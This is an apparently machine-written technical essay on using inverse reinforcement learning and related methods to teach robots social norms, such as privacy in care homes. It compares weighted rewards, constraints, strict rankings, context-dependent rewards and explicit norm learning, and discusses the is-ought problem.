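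A similar program might learn one reward for when a resident has consented and another for when the resident has not. People could inspect both rewards, but would find it harder to see what makes the network switch between them. If residents usually consent in the morning and refuse in the evening, the network might learn to switch based on the time of day instead of consent. A reviewer could check for this by testing the network with a resident who refuses in the morning.

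An agent that copies actions instead of inferring rewards still needs memory. *Chronos* (2026) describes robot tasks in which two histories end in identical observations but the expert acts differently after each, so the policy must infer the current stage of the task from the history.

The objection therefore holds against IRL with a Markov reward and a fixed state, but not against every method that infers rewards from behaviour. Newer methods have inferred rewards that depend on earlier events in simulated patrols, and have tracked the changing goals of real mice. None of these studies has yet taught a robot about consent from a realistic number of human demonstrations.

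## Prohibitions, reasons and the step from "is" to "ought"

A robot that records who has consented still needs a measure of how much consent matters. Weighted features express this as a number. Critics of IRL object to representing a norm as a number and to learning that number by watching people.

### Penalties as prices

In the garden, crossing the flower bed is as bad as six extra steps, so a robot that always takes the best route will trample the flowers to save seven. A robot that chooses as the maximum entropy model assumes gives way more gradually. If it has two routes, and the one across the bed is n steps shorter, then

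P(crosses the bed) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.296 − 0.549n))

The probability of crossing is 10% when it saves two steps, 50% at six steps, 90% at ten and 99.95% at twenty. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that this happens to any agent that chooses by such a formula with fixed weights and a positive weight on its task. As the task becomes more valuable, the agent becomes almost certain to put it first, even in situations where people never reward that.

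Their model has many copies of an agent, all facing the same situation at once, and only the copies that take the rewarded action leave successors. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of rounds and good conduct in the other 20%. A population that always puts the task first has an 11% chance of lasting ten rounds. The population that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies put the task first and 20% put conduct first. But where people never reward putting the task first, the best share of copies doing so is zero. The ideal agent therefore makes trade-offs in some situations and follows absolute rules in others, and no fixed set of weights does both perfectly.

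An agent that keeps learning can adapt to each situation, but later training can undo what it learned. Suppose an agent starts as if it had already seen people reward good conduct 99 times and the task once, so it breaks the rule 1% of the time. A hundred rounds of training that reward only the task raise this rate to about 50%. If the agent had started at 9,999 to 1, the same training would raise the rate only to 1%. A ban is the limiting case, since no amount of experience changes it. Brennan and colleagues find that a ban can help when a single violation could end the deployment, but that a mistaken ban can do harm. For example, a robot with an absolute ban on entering rooms uninvited will wait outside while a resident lies unconscious.

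A designer can also set a penalty larger than the task's highest possible reward. If the best possible delivery round is worth 20 points and an intrusion loses 1,000, the robot will never intrude on purpose. It will still accept up to a 2% risk of intruding to gain the full 20 points. That is often sensible, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, since the robot can't learn it from recordings without intrusions.

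A strict ranking goes further by putting norms above the task, however large the task reward is. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a method by Neufeld in which the agent estimates future violations and future reward separately. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. This still works when every action breaks some norm. It also lets the agent commit a violation now to prevent more later, which a filter that only removes forbidden actions at each step can't do.

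The weakness of a strict ranking is that tiny differences in risk override everything else. If one corridor has a one-in-a-million lower chance of a collision but takes an hour longer, the robot still chooses it. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance for violations. In a simulated taxi task, an agent allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent. The tolerance brings back something like a trade-off, since the agent can now break a rule once to earn more.

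People sometimes mean a norm to be weighed against other goals. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that norms range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required", and that people largely agree on the order of such terms. Most carers would accept some noise in the corridor to get hot soup to a resident sooner, and a weight describes that trade-off well.

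The designer can find out by asking carers how much time a robot would have to save to make an action acceptable. If they name a figure, the designer can use a weight. If they say no saving would be enough, a constraint fits better. If they instead describe an emergency that would justify the action, the designer needs a ranking, with helping someone in danger first, then privacy, then soup.

### Why people avoid something

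Suppose carers never take the corridor past the chapel. They may have agreed to leave it quiet for mourners, they may find it cold, or it may not lead anywhere they need to go. The recordings are the same in all three cases. To separate them, somebody has to see what happens in other circumstances:

| Reason for avoiding the corridor | If it becomes the quickest route | If somebody uses it anyway |
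|---|---|---|
| There is a norm against it | Carers still avoid it | Colleagues object |
| It is unpleasant | Carers use it if it saves enough time | Nobody minds |
| It is no use to them | Carers use it | Nobody minds |

Ordinary IRL can learn from the middle column if the recordings include such a change. The last column is a different kind of evidence because it is about how people react to each other.

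Those reactions are part of what makes something a norm. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context that enough people in the community both follow and demand that others follow. Putting milk in coffee is only a common preference because nobody demands it of others, whereas queuing for the coffee is a norm. A program that counts actions records both as things most people do.

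Arnold and colleagues list four things that people consider when they judge an action: intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, meaning what the person would have done in other circumstances. In their example, someone opens a fire hydrant, intending to get water. The reason might be to put out a fire or to cool children down in a heatwave, and during a drought either could conflict with a norm against using water. To judge the person, we would also want to know whether they would have opened the hydrant without a fire, but the recorded action is the same in every case.

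Conversely, people can follow the same norm through different actions. When someone is in pain, one carer calls a nurse and another holds the person's hand. A program with a separate feature for each action would infer that the carers disagree, although both are following the norm of attending to people in pain. A single feature for "attended to someone in pain" would fix this, but the designer would have to know the norm to think of it.

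To tell norms from preferences, Malle and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that disadvantages the person or benefits others. Everybody at an ice-cream stand would rather order immediately, so waiting in line suggests a norm, whereas eating the ice cream doesn't. Disapproval is even clearer evidence, but it is rarest in places where people behave well, and one would want to train a robot in those places.

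In 2019, they wrote that no existing algorithm could use what people give up by behaving as they do. Constraint inference now does part of this by looking for rewards that people pass up. It still can't show whether people expect the same restraint of each other. A designer could record objections and apologies as evidence of this, and in a care home it would also make sense to ask the staff.

### Letting the context choose the reward

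Norms also vary a great deal with the situation. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. Some participants listed what people are supposed to do there, and others listed what people are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. They found that 70 of the 80 prescriptions and 37 of the 80 prohibitions came up for only one place. The task may exaggerate the differences between places, since someone looking at a picture of a library is more likely to write "be quiet" than "be considerate".

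A single list of weights can handle this only if the features mention the context, as in "made noise in the library". Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, instead learn several weighted rewards and a function that decides how much each one counts:

reward in state s and context c = a₀(s, c)R₀(s) + a₁(s, c)R₁(s) + … + a_K(s, c)R_K(s)

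R₀ is the reward for the task, and each of the other rewards corresponds to one norm. A small neural network calculates the activation scores a₀ to a_K, which are never negative and add up to 1. In a variant, the agent uses only the reward with the highest score. For a domestic robot, the reward for respecting privacy might get a high score at the bathroom door and a low one in the kitchen.

The program adjusts the weights and the network together to make the demonstrator's actions as likely as possible. If an action was better than average under one of the rewards, the program raises that reward's score in similar situations.

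Keeping the context separate from the state also saves a lot of computation. Suppose a robot waiter moves around a grid of 225 squares and each of five guests either wants something or doesn't. There are 2⁵ = 32 contexts, so including them in the state gives 7,200 states. By the paper's estimate, the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of states. Updating six rewards on 225 squares, one for the task and one for each guest, therefore takes about 1/170 as much computation as updating one reward on 7,200 states.

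Guo and colleagues tested the method with 500 simulated expert demonstrations in each of two scenarios. In the first, a waiter heads for the kitchen, goes to any guest who wants a drink or a snack, and avoids disturbing the others. In the second, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only if the runner stops there. The stop lasts just four time steps.

With one guest or supply point, the new method and three older ones all learned to help every time. But in the marathon, maximum entropy IRL and a related method never learned to stay away when the runner didn't need help, while the new method made no such mistakes. With five guests or supply points, those two older methods were too slow to include. Bayesian IRL also learned to serve five guests, but it did worse than the new method in the marathon, even with all 500 demonstrations. The new method's running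 time grew linearly with the number of guests or supply points, while the older methods' running time grew exponentially.

The saving depends on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the context. In a care home they often do. For example, a robot that enters a bedroom may wake the resident. The agent also doesn't predict how the context will change, so it wouldn't hurry to finish a noisy job before the afternoon rest.

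The method therefore answers the objection about context, and its activation scores partly answer the one about strength. But it cannot represent what a community expects. The program would learn the same rewards whether the simulated waiter served guests out of duty or because it enjoyed their company.

### When the demonstrators do wrong

Suppose the people in the recordings are dishonest. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper. A shopper who pays gains 30, while one who steals it gains 60 but loses 100 if caught. If the probability of being caught is p, stealing is worth 60 − 100p on average, which is more than 30 whenever p is below 30%. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would then learn to steal, and so would an IRL program that learned from that agent.

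Honest behaviour can also mislead the program. If p is 40%, stealing is worth only 20, so even a selfish shopper pays, as does one who thinks stealing is wrong. Recordings from this shop can't show whether the demonstrators minded stealing or only minded being caught. A robot whose learned reward penalised only getting caught would steal in a shop without a guard.

The obvious answer, to learn only from people who behave well, is reasonable, but it takes its standard of good behaviour from the designer and not from the data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, by Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York pavement. Whoever chose which pedestrians it should watch had already decided what good behaviour was.

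This is an instance of a more general argument, going back to the philosopher David Hume, that facts about what *is* the case can't by themselves prove what *ought* to be. "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" is a bad argument whether or not its premise is true. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies this to learning values from behaviour. People use "values" to mean both what they happen to prefer and principles they can defend. Observation can establish what people prefer, but it can't justify a principle.

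An extra premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", could close the gap. The argument would then be valid, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and people don't want to share all the values they see in others. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that more data can't close the gap, because what people chose and what they ought to have chosen are different questions. It also says that assuming human values take the form of a utility function is itself a moral commitment.

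Kim and colleagues propose to get principles from moral philosophy and use observation only to check facts. One of their principles is that if some reasons justify an action for one person, they must justify it for everyone to whom they apply. They write the thief's plan as

I want an item on display, and I can get away with stealing it → I will steal it

and then ask whether the thief could rationally believe that the plan would still work if everybody with the same reasons acted on them. It wouldn't, because shops would install better security and nobody could get away with it. The plan is therefore unethical. Whether shops would really do this is a factual question, and a program could help to answer it from data.

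The test covers the reasons for an action as well as the action itself, which IRL can't do. But the result depends on how the reasons are described. A thief could add "and it is raining, and my name is Edgar" to his reasons, and so few people would meet those conditions that his plan would still work if they all followed it. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the reasons be stated as the most general conditions the person takes to justify the action. That rule is difficult to apply to a robot, because somebody must first decide what its reasons are. People also disagree about the principles, and Kim and colleagues say that defending theirs in detail is beyond the scope of the article.

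### Using behaviour as evidence

The is–ought argument shows that a reward isn't justified just because it fits people's behaviour well. The reward may still be right, and a machine may still learn something right by watching people. Children learn not to steal partly by watching their parents, and they can be right that stealing is wrong long before they can justify that belief. Kim and colleagues distinguish how to teach ethics to a machine from what would justify those ethics, and they accept that rewarding behaviour the trainers already consider right can be a practical way to teach.

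IRL also needs a less ambitious premise than "machines ought to have our values". A care home might decide that its robot ought to treat residents the way the staff, on reflection, believe residents should be treated. That premise is a moral choice that people can dispute. Once they accept it, recordings become evidence of what the staff believe, which the program can weigh against other evidence, such as what the staff say in training sessions. This approach relies on the distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) between the preferences people reveal in their behaviour and those they would have if they were informed and rational.

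The program then needs a model of how behaviour departs from considered values. One common reason for the gap is that people are still learning. Suppose a new carer knocks on 50% of visits in the first week, 70% in the second, 90% in the third and 95% in the fourth. The pooled rate is 76%, which gives a maximum entropy weight of 1.2 on knocking, while the last week alone gives 2.9. A program that models this improvement would rely more on the later weeks.

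In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically for two kinds of learner. One has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero over time. The other gradually approaches a policy that favours better actions, like the action model in Bayesian IRL. For each kind, they prove either that some method of inferring the reward has a guarantee or that no such guarantee is possible.

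Giving extra weight to later behaviour corrects for inexperience but not for bad intentions. Shoplifters also improve with practice, so the program will learn from the most skilful thefts. Other clues may help, such as the fact that thieves hide what they do. Asking people is also useful, though Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely do what they consciously believe is immoral, and instead redescribe their actions to make them seem acceptable. Somebody still has to say which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring any preferences.

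### Learning obligations in a supermarket

Even if all the weights are right, a robot that can only add them up can give little explanation for its actions. It could report that knocking scored higher than barging in, but not that the resident has a right to privacy. Arnold and colleagues write that such an agent "might know what to do, but not why to do it". They also say that IRL leaves nothing explicit to inspect or change, which overstates the problem for weighted features, since a designer can read and edit the weights. But a resident can't correct a weight by saying "please don't come in after nine", whereas a robot with written norms could add that rule to its list.

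Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn explicit norms from demonstrations without inferring a reward. Their rules are simple:

- If the demonstrators always take the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there.
- If they take different actions, all of those actions are permitted.
- Any action that nobody takes is forbidden, unless the learner has other evidence.

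The learner then practises the task, choosing only among permitted actions.

They tested this in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers have to find a basket without bumping into things or breaking other rules. The demonstrations were 1,000 runs by a trained agent. Of the 437 positions in the shop, 88 are inaccessible or next to the basket. The learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the other 349, or 80%. The learner could do the task almost every time from the start, while an agent without demonstrations needed about 1,500 practice runs to become reliable.

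This is impressive as a shortcut for learning, but most of the 278 obligations are probably just the quickest way to the basket. Scheutz and Little admit that an "obligation" may be only the best action. Alcaraz makes the same criticism with the example of someone who takes the lift to the tenth floor instead of the stairs, which is convenient but not a duty. Only one action was left in 80% of the positions, so the learner was mostly copying the demonstrator. A comparison with ordinary imitation learning would be fairer, and the researchers plan to make one.

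The method also assumes that every demonstrator behaves acceptably. In the garden, one person out of thirteen crossed the flower bed, so the learner would infer that crossing is permitted. Without that person, it would infer that crossing is forbidden. The number of people who went round doesn't affect either conclusion.

Scheutz and Little report that their learner never breaks a norm, but this result depends on demonstrators who never break one and on a world where actions always succeed. If each move had a 5% chance of failing, a 20-step walk would include at least one failure 64% of the time. The robot could then end up somewhere no demonstrator had been, where it would treat every action as forbidden.

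A second program looks for more general norms. It compares runs, finds the places they all pass through, and checks which facts change there. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay, and be at the exit. These norms mix duties with ordinary steps of the task, since nobody is obliged to buy anything. "Pay at some point" also isn't quite the same as the norm against shoplifting, because someone who pays for milk and then pockets some cheese has obeyed it.

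For comparison, Scheutz and Little ran maximum entropy IRL on the basket task. It recovered roughly the same reward as the demonstrator's, with a large bonus for reaching the basket and a small penalty per step, but took about 50 hours. They conclude that IRL is impractical for all but very simple tasks.

That figure probably reflects the implementation more than the method. With 437 positions, five actions and 100 steps, one backward and one forward pass of Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm take about 440,000 simple calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second or less. Fifty hours would be enough for well over 100,000 updates. The program may have retrained an agent in the simulator after every update, but the researchers don't describe their code or hardware. The worry about larger tasks is better founded, because the waiter and marathon tests had exponential running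 times.

### Putting weights on written norms

A compromise is to write the norms down and learn only how much each one matters. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, express norms as formulas in temporal logic and give each one a weight. The agent tries to minimise

total cost = w₁ × violation cost of norm 1 + w₂ × violation cost of norm 2 + …

where the violation cost is, as before, the discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the norm to hold. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. To learn them, the program compares the demonstrator's choices with those of an agent that follows the norms under the current weights but sometimes makes mistakes. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together.

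The test was a three-by-three grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One norm is to always be in the top-left cell (the "good" cell), and the other is never to be in the cell between that one and the start (the "bad" cell). The agent has to break the first norm until it reaches the good cell, and the weights determine how long a detour it takes to keep the second. The test also included two false norms that the demonstrator didn't follow, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". Each set of demonstrations had ten runs of ten steps.

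| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Learned weights (good cell, bad cell) | Total learned weight on the false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

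In the first three rows, the learned weights differ from the demonstrator's but lead to exactly the same policy. The behaviour changes only when the second weight passes about 1.8, 9.5 or 14 times the first, so all ratios between two adjacent thresholds explain the demonstrations equally well. In the last row, the demonstrator had given up on the good cell, but the program inferred a slight preference for avoiding it, and the learned policy was wrong in some positions.

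An agent like this can name the norms it broke and say that it kept a more important one. It can also recognise a conflict between two norms, which a single reward does not show. But the weights still let the agent trade one norm against another. If the norm about the good cell has enough weight, the agent goes through the bad cell, so a norm that nothing should outweigh still needs a constraint or a strict ranking.

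Arnold and colleagues propose such a constraint for their own small grid, where the agent can reach either of two goals. The nearer goal may also have the higher reward, but a written norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the other goal.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is also slow. At every step, the agent considers every combination of norms it could suspend, and N norms have 2^N combinations. Twenty norms have more than a million, so they consider the method impractical for real systems as it stands.

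Somebody also has to supply the list. Malle and colleagues recommend starting a robot with norms that researchers have identified for its role and community, then letting it refine them through instruction, observation and feedback. For a nursing robot, they would begin with surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. Unlike recordings of people following a norm, these sources can include the reasons for it.
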